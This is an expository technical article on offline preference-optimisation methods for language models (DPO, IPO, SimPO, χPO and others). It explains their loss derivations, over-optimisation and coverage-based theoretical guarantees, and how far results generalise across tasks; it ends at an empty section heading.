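# How far results on offline preference optimisation and its over-optimisation fixes carry across tasks and baselines

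## Offline preference optimisation, over-optimisation and what a general claim covers

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then learns from written examples to follow instructions (supervised fine-tuning). After that it learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. The chosen response is written $y_w$ (for "winning") and the rejected response $y_l$ (for "losing").

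Offline preference optimisation carries out this last stage on a fixed set of pairs. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses "offline" to mean that the pairs do not come from interactive data collection with the model in training. In online training, the current model keeps generating new responses, which people or other models then score or compare. Offline training takes fewer resources because it requires no sampling from the model or new judgements along the way.

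*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known offline method, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Many variants have followed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by what they change: the data, the learning framework, the constraint that keeps the model near its starting point, or a property of the trained model, such as a bias towards long responses. Some variants are claimed to produce better responses than DPO, and others to prevent over-optimisation, in which the model's responses get worse while the training objective keeps improving. Researchers often support these claims with results from one dataset and one competing method, and it is unclear how much a developer with a different dataset can learn from them.

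### From a preference pair to the DPO loss

Before DPO, the standard way to learn from comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, which assigns a score to any response. They then use a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a single loss function can replace both steps. Most later methods alter one part of its derivation.

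It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a reward gap of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward option to 73%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, which work in much the same way.

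RLHF then looks for the model $\pi$ that earns as much reward as possible without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the supervised fine-tuned model from which training begins:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the model itself generates, and β sets how strongly it is penalised. The penalty is needed because a learned reward is only accurate near the responses it was trained on.

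This objective has an exact solution. With some algebra, maximising it turns out to be the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

and $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best model is $\pi^*$. It is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. At β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a response's weight by about 2.7; at β = 1 the same extra reward multiplies it by about 1.1.

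The formula is of little direct use, since $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response. But it is possible to turn it round and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. If we substitute the rest and put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, the negative log-likelihood of the annotator's choice becomes the DPO loss:

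$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\rho),\qquad \rho=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. The quantity ρ measures how much the model has shifted towards the chosen response, relative to the rejected one, since training began.

In an invented example, the reference model gives the chosen summary of a forum post a log-probability of −50 and the rejected summary −48, so it slightly favours the rejected one. The model starts out identical to the reference, so ρ is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. After some training, the model gives the two summaries −49 and −51. The chosen one has gained 1 and the rejected one has lost 3, so ρ = 4. With β = 0.1, σ(βρ) = σ(0.4) = 0.599 and the loss has fallen to 0.513. The pair also has less effect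 on the next update, because its gradient is weighted by σ(−βρ), which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.401. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because a naive version without it could make the model degenerate.

If training had instead taken the two log-probabilities to −52 and −54, the chosen summary's would have fallen by 2 and the rejected one's by 6, so ρ would again be 4 and the loss would again be 0.513. But the chosen summary would now be about seven times less likely than it was at the start. The lost probability would go to responses outside the pair, and this pair's loss doesn't depend on whether those responses are any good.

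### What IPO and SimPO change

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF concerns their optimal solutions and depends on assumptions, including that the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) examined the case where annotators always prefer one response to another. Under this model, a preference probability of exactly 1 requires an infinite gap in reward. The optimal model then gives the rejected response zero probability whatever the value of β, so the penalty for leaving the reference model no longer works.

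Recorded preferences can easily be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people would prefer $y_w$, three annotators would all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and with one annotator per pair the recorded preference is always 0 or 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that unanimous preferences cause fewer problems for RLHF in practice, because developers' reward models underfit and so never reach the infinite reward differences that such preferences imply. DPO has no separate reward model that could underfit in this way.

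Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses a squared loss, with τ in the role of β:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(\rho-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as ρ grows, whereas IPO sets a fixed target for ρ and penalises overshooting it as much as falling short by the same amount. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the pair above, at ρ = 4, has an IPO loss of 1. At ρ = 10 its IPO loss would be 25, while its DPO loss would fall to 0.313.

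IPO's target is relative to the reference model's preference, a point that *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) makes precise. Our reference model favoured the rejected summary by 2, so a perfect IPO fit, which shifts the margin by 5 towards the chosen summary, leaves the model favouring the chosen summary by 3. If the reference model had favoured the rejected summary by 8, the same shift would leave the model still favouring the rejected summary by 3.

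Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed, departs further from DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)$$

SimPO drops the reference model, scores each response by its average log-probability per token, and requires the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by a margin γ. Meng and colleagues argue that this average is closer to the quantity that guides generation. They found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs.

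This can happen with our pair. If the chosen summary has 25 tokens and the rejected one 30, their log-probabilities of −49 and −51 average −1.96 and −1.70 per token. DPO already counts the pair as correctly ordered, but SimPO, which compares per-token values, gives it a loss of 1.33 with β = 2 and γ = 0.5, so the pair still contributes a large gradient.

β means different things in these methods. Tang and colleagues put DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, into one family, in which each loss is a convex function of βρ. They write IPO as $(\beta\rho-1)^2$, so β = 0.1 puts the target for ρ at 10, whereas the version above puts it at 5. SimPO has no reference model, and its β only scales the gap between two per-token averages; Meng and colleagues recommend values between 2.0 and 2.5. Running every loss at β = 0.1 therefore does not give them equivalent settings.

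### Over-optimisation and how it differs from overfitting

Over-optimisation means that true quality falls while the training objective, or some stand-in for quality, keeps improving. The idea comes from work on reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained a second, proxy reward model on its labels. They then optimised against the proxy and measured the gold score. Too much optimisation against an imperfect proxy can lower the gold score, which is an instance of Goodhart's law (a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it).

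DPO trains no separate reward model, but $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ acts as an implicit one and can be wrong in the same way as a separate one. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight dip in DPO's win rate late in their dialogue training and asked whether this was over-optimisation. The later *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in DPO, IPO and SLiC, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

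Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that over-optimisation is a counterfactual problem, distinct from overfitting. A model overfits when it learns the accidents of its training data and does badly on fresh data of the same kind. Over-optimisation arises because the preference pairs record how annotators judged certain responses, but not how they would have judged others, and a model in training can move towards those other responses.

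Suppose every summary in a dataset has between 20 and 60 words. A developer can detect overfitting with held-out pairs from the same dataset, because an overfitted model will order the training pairs well and the held-out pairs badly. But a model might order both sets well and still have drifted into writing 150-word summaries. The held-out pairs contain no summaries of that length, so accuracy on them would not reveal the drift, and the developer has to score the model's own summaries to detect it.

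In offline preference optimisation, the penalty for moving away from the reference model gives less protection than the derivation suggests. The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is averaged over the model's own current responses, whereas an offline loss is evaluated only on responses in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show that, near the start of training, the loss amounts to a reward for raising the average of ρ plus a penalty on the average of ρ², both taken over the pairs in the dataset. A model can therefore keep that penalty small while moving far from the reference model on other responses.

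If the preference pairs lack the information needed to prevent over-optimisation offline, no change to the loss will help. Huang and colleagues think that existing methods instead make poor use of the information in the pairs, so they propose χPO, a modified DPO loss. Online training addresses the problem by collecting judgements on the new responses, which many developers cannot afford.

The terminology is loose. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write of "overfitting" when a few unanimous labels drive ρ towards infinity. This is overfitting in the ordinary sense, since more annotators would reveal the mistake. But the resulting large shift in probability may also move the model towards responses the data don't cover, so one training run can have both problems.

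### The usual tasks

Here, a task is a set of prompts with its preference data and its way of scoring responses. A few tasks recur throughout this literature. The table shows Reddit TL;DR and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues as Rafailov and colleagues used them, and UltraFeedback, a dataset with varied instructions, as Meng and colleagues used it.

| Training pairs | Test prompts | Opponent | Score |
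|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR: summaries of forum posts, with human preferences | Held-out posts | Human-written summary | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless: 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a human preference | Held-out dialogues | The chosen response in the dataset | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge |
| UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2: 805 questions from five datasets | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and adjusted for length, GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
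| UltraFeedback | Arena-Hard: 500 technical problems | An earlier GPT-4 | Win rate, GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
| UltraFeedback | MT-Bench: 80 questions in eight categories | None | Rating from 1 to 10, GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo as judge |

Win rates from different rows are not comparable. DPO's win rate was about 61% on TL;DR and 15.1% (adjusted for length) on AlpacaEval 2 with a Mistral 7B base model, but much of that gap may be due to the different opponents. The rows also differ in how close the test is to the training data. For TL;DR and the Anthropic dialogues, the test prompts come from the same dataset as the training data, while models trained on UltraFeedback are tested on prompts from other sources.

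Experiments that name the same dataset can train on different preference pairs. Meng and colleagues used UltraFeedback's own pairs for models that had only had basic fine-tuning. For models that had already had extensive instruction training, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had the starting model write five new responses to each. An automatic ranker, PairRM, scored the five, and the best and worst became the pair. These new pairs represent the starting model's own responses much better, which matters a good deal if poor coverage causes over-optimisation.

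### What "method A beats method B" can range over

A claim that one method beats another can be broad in some respects and narrow in others. These respects include the training task, the test set, the model family, the scale, the baseline, the settings of both methods (including when training stops), and the scorer.

The evidence for SimPO was broader than most. Meng and colleagues wrote that it "consistently and significantly outperforms existing approaches", and their main comparison covered eight competing methods and three benchmarks in four set-ups, which varied the model family (Mistral and Llama 3) and the amount of earlier instruction training. But the models all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all four set-ups drew their preference prompts from UltraFeedback. The comparison therefore provides a fair amount of evidence about how SimPO performs across starting models, but very little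 about how it performs across training tasks.

SimPO's lead over DPO also depended on the test set. In the two Mistral set-ups, SimPO led by 6.4 and 5.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and by 6.2 and 4.7 points on Arena-Hard, but the two methods tied in both set-ups on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge. SimPO did not beat every other method either. With the instruction-trained Mistral, CPO, which adds a supervised fine-tuning term to its loss, scored 22.6% on Arena-Hard against SimPO's 21.0%, though a gap that small could easily be noise. Even so, it is safer to say that SimPO beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard than to say that it beats existing approaches.

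A baseline is hard to separate from its settings, since "DPO" in a results table means DPO with a particular β, learning rate and length of training. Rafailov and colleagues reported that they had not meaningfully tuned β in their summarisation experiment, so a later method that beat those numbers might only have beaten an untuned baseline. Results can also depend on how the scorer is prompted. When they checked GPT-4 as a judge by comparing DPO with PPO, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time under one prompt and 54% under another that added conciseness as a criterion. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

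### Two senses of generality

When people say that a result generalises, they may mean that a trained model does well on new test sets, or that a method's advantage recurs after retraining on another task's data.

Rafailov and colleagues took DPO and PPO models they had trained on Reddit posts and tested them on summarising news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. DPO kept its lead, winning 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries to PPO's 26%, at each method's better sampling temperature. Neither model was trained on news articles, so the experiment cannot show which method would do better if trained on preference pairs about news.

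In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) retrained models with many offline losses on TL;DR and UltraFeedback, and extended the comparison to mathematical reasoning, with several model families and sizes. Advantages reported in earlier papers often disappeared once every method was properly tuned.

An invented example shows why neither kind of evidence can replace the other. A team trains one model with method A and another with method B on forum summaries, and A's model leads by 60% to 55% when compared against human-written summaries. On news articles, with no further training, A's model still leads, by 45% to 40%. The team then returns to the starting model and retrains it, once with each method, on pairs of customer-service replies. This time B leads by 58% to 52%, perhaps because many of the service pairs are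 near-duplicates with arbitrary labels and A overfits those labels. A's summarisation model kept its lead on new articles, but that result did not predict how method A would perform when trained on new data.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose that A leads by five points whenever the team trains and tests on the same kind of data, whether that is summaries, service replies or explanations of code, because it fits each dataset's patterns very closely. Its summarisation model has learned to answer everything in two sentences, so on service questions, where customers need step-by-step instructions, it loses to B's summarisation model by 30% to 38%. A would then be the better choice for a developer with a new set of preference pairs, and B for one who wants to train once on summaries and use the model for everything.

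## What proofs establish about resistance to over-optimisation

A theorem about a training method holds on every task that meets its assumptions, including untested tasks. That would be very useful to a developer with a new dataset, since experiments cover only a few datasets. The main theorems on over-optimisation concern how many preference pairs a method needs. This number depends on coverage, which is how well the pairs represent the responses a candidate model would give.

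### Covering one policy or every policy

Theorists call a language model a policy: a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The policy class Π is the set of policies that training could produce, such as one network with every possible setting of its weights. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference model generated the responses in the pairs, and they measure the coverage of a policy π with the coefficient

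$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

A high coefficient means poor coverage. The reference model has a coefficient of 1, the lowest possible. If a policy always gives the same response, its coefficient is 2 when the reference model assigns that response probability 1/2, and 200 when that probability is 1/200.

Suppose a developer wants the trained model's average true reward to be at most ε below that of a comparison policy π\*. Under a single-policy guarantee, the number of pairs needed grows with the coefficient of π\* alone. The guarantee holds for every π\* at once, so the trained model does about as well as the best policy that the data cover well. The reference model is one possible π\*, so with enough pairs the trained model can't end up much worse than the model it started from.

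Under an all-policy guarantee, the number of preference pairs needed grows with the largest coverage coefficient in the policy class. One policy that the data cover badly can make this guarantee useless, even if the developer only wants to match a policy that the data cover well. The known guarantees for DPO are of this weaker type.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, use an example with three responses to show how poor coverage can make the learned reward wrong. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares response 1 with response 2 a thousand times, but with response 3 only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, response 3 has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it does, the best-fitting reward puts response 3 infinitely far above response 1, and a model trained on this reward will always give response 3, whose true reward is 0. As with other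 unanimous preferences, a KL penalty doesn't prevent this, whatever its weight.

With unlimited pairs and fixed comparison frequencies, the fitted reward would converge to the true one. Errors in the fitted reward arise because the dataset is finite and some comparisons are rare.

The standard remedy is pessimism, which means rating a response lower when there is little data about it. After a thousand comparisons, the reward gap between responses 1 and 2 almost certainly lies between about 0.86 and 1.14. After one comparison, nearly any gap between responses 1 and 3 is plausible. A learner that scores each response at the low end of its plausible range will therefore avoid response 3.

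*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that pessimism gives a single-policy guarantee because the learner can do worse than the comparison policy only by as much as it underrates that policy. Its estimates for badly covered policies can be very wrong, as long as they aren't too high. Online training can instead use optimism, trying uncertain responses to get feedback on them.

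### The χPO loss

It is hard to compute how uncertain a language model's implicit reward is for every possible response. Huang and colleagues avoid this computation by using a penalty based mainly on the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence. The χ² divergence is half the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-1)^2$ over the reference model's responses. The coverage coefficient equals one plus twice this divergence, so a χ² penalty directly penalises poor coverage.

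The KL and χ² divergences are nearly equal for small changes. If a model moves from a 50/50 choice between two responses to 60/40, both are about 0.02. But if it moves all its probability to a response that had probability 1/200, the KL divergence is 5.3 and the χ² divergence is 99.5.

The resulting method, χPO, takes the DPO loss and replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability under the reference model:

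$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\phi(z_w)-\phi(z_l)]\big),\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z,\qquad z=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The full version also clips the expression inside σ, because z can become very large for long responses. The logarithm is needed because the best policy under a pure χ² penalty can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and DPO's method of solving for the reward then fails.

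The extra z lets χPO fit a reward gap with a smaller increase in probability. Suppose β = 0.1 and one response has a reward 1 unit higher than another whose probability hasn't changed. To fit this gap, DPO has to multiply the better response's probability by about 22,000, and χPO by about 9. For responses that lose probability, z is small and χPO behaves much like DPO.

χPO also separates the two training runs from the earlier summarisation example, which had the same DPO loss of 0.513. In the run where the chosen summary gained log-probability (from −50 to −49), the χPO loss at β = 0.1 is 0.414. In the run where both summaries became less likely, it is 0.508.

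### The main bound

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of policy π, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that minimises the χPO loss on $n$ pairs. Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\varepsilon_n\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}+\beta\,C^{\pi^*}+\frac{\varepsilon_n^2}{\beta},\qquad \varepsilon_n^2=V_{\max}^2\,e^{4R_{\max}}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

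for every comparison policy π\* at once. True rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, $V_{\max}$ caps the gap between the implicit rewards of any two responses, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The quantity $\varepsilon_n$ describes how inaccurate the fitted reward gaps are on responses from the reference model.

The term $\varepsilon_n\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ is ordinary estimation error, which more data reduces. The bias, $\beta C^{\pi^*}$, arises because the penalty makes χPO underrate a good policy that differs from the reference model. The over-optimisation error, $\varepsilon_n^2/\beta$, is the amount by which χPO can overrate the policy it selects. Raising β increases the bias and lowers the over-optimisation error.

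The χ² penalty limits over-optimisation because it grows faster than the error in a policy's estimated reward. As the policy moves towards badly covered responses, the error grows at most like $\varepsilon_n\sqrt{C^\pi}$, while the penalty grows like $\beta C^\pi$, so the penalty eventually exceeds the error, however wrong the fitted reward is. The KL penalty can grow as slowly as $\beta\log C^\pi$, as it does for a policy that always gives the same response, and the error can then exceed it.

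The best β depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which a developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data. If β is set without knowing $C^{\pi^*}$, there is still a single-policy guarantee, but it is weaker because the bound grows with $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root.

### A case where DPO fails

Huang and colleagues also construct a problem in which DPO fails and χPO doesn't. It has one prompt and four responses. The reference model gives a safe response with probability 1/2, each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and a worthless filler response the rest of the time. One rare response is excellent and the other is bad. The policy class allows only the true reward function and one that swaps the rewards of the two rare responses.

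With n = 100 pairs, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The two reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the construction assumes that the tie is broken in favour of the wrong one. The table gives the resulting probabilities at β = 0.05, calculated from the formulas for the best policy under each penalty.

| Response | Reference model | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
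|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 94.9% |
| Rare, excellent | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Rare, bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 99.5% | 5.1% |
| Filler | 49% | 0 | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

DPO multiplies the bad response's weight by $e^{20}$ and the safe one's by $e^{10}$, more than offsetting the bad response's low starting probability. The average true reward is 0.255 under the reference model, 0.002 under DPO and 0.474 under χPO. The general bound for χPO limits the bad response's probability to 1/(βn), or 20%, up to a constant factor.

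DPO nearly eliminates the safe response here, even though that response is in the data and wins most of its comparisons with the filler. It moves towards the bad response, which no pair in the dataset favours, because the policy class only covers cases in which one of the two rare responses is excellent. Researchers have often seen DPO lower the probability of chosen responses in practice, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this kind of extrapolation to unseen responses may be one cause.

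Raising β helps DPO in this example, but the fix works less and less well, relative to χPO, as the dataset grows. At β = 0.2, DPO gives the bad response a probability of only about 10%, and the average true reward is 0.42, not far below χPO's. In a version of the problem with two prompts and n preference pairs, DPO's shortfall at these higher values of β is at least of order 1/log n, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n. Going from 100 pairs to a million divides 1/log n by 3 and 1/√n by 100. So the example is strong evidence that DPO makes poor use of large datasets in the worst case, but weaker evidence that a well-tuned DPO would do badly on a small one.

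### The dispute over adding a supervised loss

A simpler proposal is to keep the DPO loss and add a supervised loss that rewards the model for giving the chosen response. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call this regularised preference optimisation (RPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\eta\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

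One example has three responses, a, b and c, and a single preference pair in which a beats b. DPO can drive its loss to zero by giving b no probability, however it divides the rest between a and c. One solution gives c a probability of 50%, although c is the worst response and was unlikely at the start. The supervised loss rules out such solutions, because it keeps falling until a has all the probability.

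The proof of the general result begins with a different, pessimistic method. For each policy, an imaginary adversary picks a reward function that makes the policy look bad, but is penalised if that function fits the preference pairs poorly. The method chooses the policy that does best against this adversary. Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for this method, with a shortfall that shrinks like 1/√n.

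Running this method on a language model would be impractical, since every change to the policy requires a new search over reward functions. Liu and colleagues therefore reverse the order, choosing the reward function first and then the best policy for it. That policy is given by the same exact formula that DPO uses, and substituting the formula leaves the DPO loss plus a supervised loss. But the two orders are guaranteed to give the same answer only if the class of reward functions is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) or behaves as if it were.

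Linear reward models satisfy this condition, but neural networks generally don't, and Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail without it. Their counterexample is essentially the four-response problem. The two candidate policies give the safe and filler responses the same probabilities, so when the data contain neither rare response, the supervised loss can't distinguish the candidates either. However heavily that loss is weighted, breaking the tie the wrong way still leads to the bad response. They prove that this happens with probability at least 6%, however many pairs the data contain.

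If the class in the counterexample were convex, it would also contain the average of the two reward functions. This average gives the safe response and both rare responses a reward of 0.5. The best policy for it gives the safe response about 98% of the time, because the rare ones start out so unlikely. The supervised loss would be lower for this policy than for the two extreme ones, because this policy makes the responses in the data more likely. But the class doesn't contain the average, so training cannot find this cautious policy.

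Both theorems are correct, and the dispute is about which policy classes resemble a language model. Huang and colleagues are right that convexity is unrealistic for neural networks, so Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish that the practical loss resists over-optimisation in a language model. But the counterexample's class of only two policies is also unlike a language model, which can represent many compromises between two extremes. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee but gives little indication of how often the supervised loss fails on real data.

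### Which assumptions hold on real tasks

The χPO theorem makes four main assumptions, and each is more plausible on some tasks than on others.

The guarantees for χPO and for DPO with a supervised loss assume that the preference pairs come from the reference model. This assumption is the easiest to check, and UltraFeedback, one of the field's most common training sets, violates it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pool of different models, including GPT-4, wrote UltraFeedback's responses, so the guarantees don't apply to it. Liu and colleagues' version of the assumption is somewhat weaker and requires a known baseline policy that the data cover well.

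The pairs that Meng and colleagues regenerated with the starting model come closer to meeting the theorem's assumption, but don't quite meet it. A ranker selected both responses in each pair, whereas the theorem requires two independent samples and a noisy preference between them.

Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, a method that works without knowledge of where the responses came from. It splits the dataset into several parts and trains a DPO-like model on each. It then gives each response a probability based on the lowest value that any of these models assigns to it, after an adjustment for each prompt. The models tend to disagree where data are scarce, so the lowest value is small there, which makes PEPO pessimistic without an explicit estimate of uncertainty.

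PEPO has a single-policy guarantee, but only in the tabular setting, where what the model learns about one prompt and response doesn't carry over to similar ones. The guarantee weakens as the number of possible responses grows, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ responses of 20 tokens. The theorem also requires many more models than Barla and colleagues trained. With 1,000 prompts, 1,000 possible responses and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives 84 models, while their language-model experiments used two or three. In most of those experiments they also took the minimum token by token, which is faster but isn't the procedure in the theorem. They list a guarantee for general policy classes with an unknown data distribution as an open question.

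χPO's guarantee assumes a **realisable policy class**, meaning one that contains the best policy under χPO's penalty. A large model that updates all its weights may come close to this, but a small model or one that trains few parameters may not. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies DPO when realisability fails. Each policy corresponds to an implicit reward, and DPO in effect selects the policy whose implicit reward is closest to the true one. If none matches exactly, the resulting policy is unreliable. The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds trainable variables to the loss so that it can fit rewards that the policy alone cannot express.

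The assumption also matters for comparisons between DPO and RLHF. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that exact versions of the two achieve equal true reward when the reward and policy classes are both rich enough. That result doesn't carry over to a policy class that lacks the optimal policy.

**Bounded rewards.** Any finite set of responses has a maximum reward, but that maximum may be large. The number of preference pairs required by the χPO bound grows with $e^{4R_{\max}}$, which is about 55 when $R_{\max}$ is 1 and about 485 million when it is 5. A reward gap of 5 corresponds to a preference probability of 99.3%, which seems ordinary when comparing a correct answer with a wrong one in mathematics. Near-certain preferences contain little information about the size of the gap, since annotators almost never choose the worse response. Huang and colleagues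 consider the exponential factor intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. The bound is therefore much weaker for tasks with clear right answers than for matters of taste, such as the style of a summary.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has one hidden reward, which rules out cyclic preferences. Groups of people can easily produce such cycles. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

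When preferences don't come from a hidden reward, there may be no best response, so theorists look for a minimax winner, the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee in this setting. They construct two problems in which the data cover a minimax winner well, with a coverage coefficient of at most 2. For any method and any number of preference pairs, there is at least one of the two problems on which some opponent would win, on average, at least 53% of comparisons against the trained policy. No opponent can win more than half against a minimax winner.

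With general preferences, good data on one policy are not enough, because a developer has to know how a policy would do against every opponent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons of A with B and of B with C also show how A would do against C, but this inference fails for general preferences. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for an iterative version of χPO under a stronger condition than coverage of one policy. For every policy a developer considers, the data must cover some opponent that does nearly as well against it as any other could. This is less demanding than covering every policy, but a developer cannot easily check it.

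### What a proof can carry to a new task

Even where the assumptions hold, the bounds are far too loose to predict a language model's performance. A 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights has up to $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so log |Π| is about 78 billion. Dividing by the 170,000 pairs in Anthropic's dialogue dataset and taking the square root gives over 600, before any of the other factors, while the true reward might only range from 0 to 1. A finer measure of the model's complexity would give a smaller figure, but the useful part of the theorem is how the error changes with coverage, β and the amount of data.

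The bounds also don't rank the methods consistently. Barla and colleagues work out how the required number of pairs grows in the tabular setting when the developer doesn't know the coverage coefficient C. The table omits constants and factors that depend on the reward or the number of prompts, and adds two invented cases. In it, A is the number of possible responses.

| Method | Growth in pairs needed | C = 10, A = 1,000 | C = 100, A = 10 |
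|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | C² × A | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| DPO with a supervised loss | C⁴ × A | 10 million | 1 billion |
| PEPO | C × A² | 10 million | 10,000 |

χPO has the best bound when there are many responses and fairly good coverage, and PEPO has the best bound when there are few responses and poor coverage. Even within one column, the order of the bounds need not be the order in which the methods would perform. Each figure is an upper limit on the pairs needed, and a method with a high limit may simply be harder to analyse.

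The results against DPO are also worst-case results. They show that DPO fails badly on some problems, but a given dataset may not resemble those problems. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes that the χ² penalty has a strictly better worst-case guarantee than the KL penalty, but that the two differ little when the policy class doesn't allow large departures from the reference model. When a high β keeps the model near its starting point, theory gives little reason to expect χPO to beat DPO.

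All these theorems concern the policy that exactly minimises a loss, whereas developers often stop training after one pass through the data. Stopping early can itself limit how far a model moves from its starting point, so a practical DPO run may avoid the failure the theory describes. Or it may fail because of the path training takes, which the theory doesn't cover.

If a new task meets the assumptions and β is suitable, these proofs limit how far χPO can fall short of a well-covered policy, and the limit doesn't depend on how badly the data cover the other candidates. No comparable limit is known for DPO. This is a reason to test χPO alongside other methods when coverage is poor, but the proofs cannot show which method will produce the better model on that task.

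## Experiments that trace over-optimisation during training

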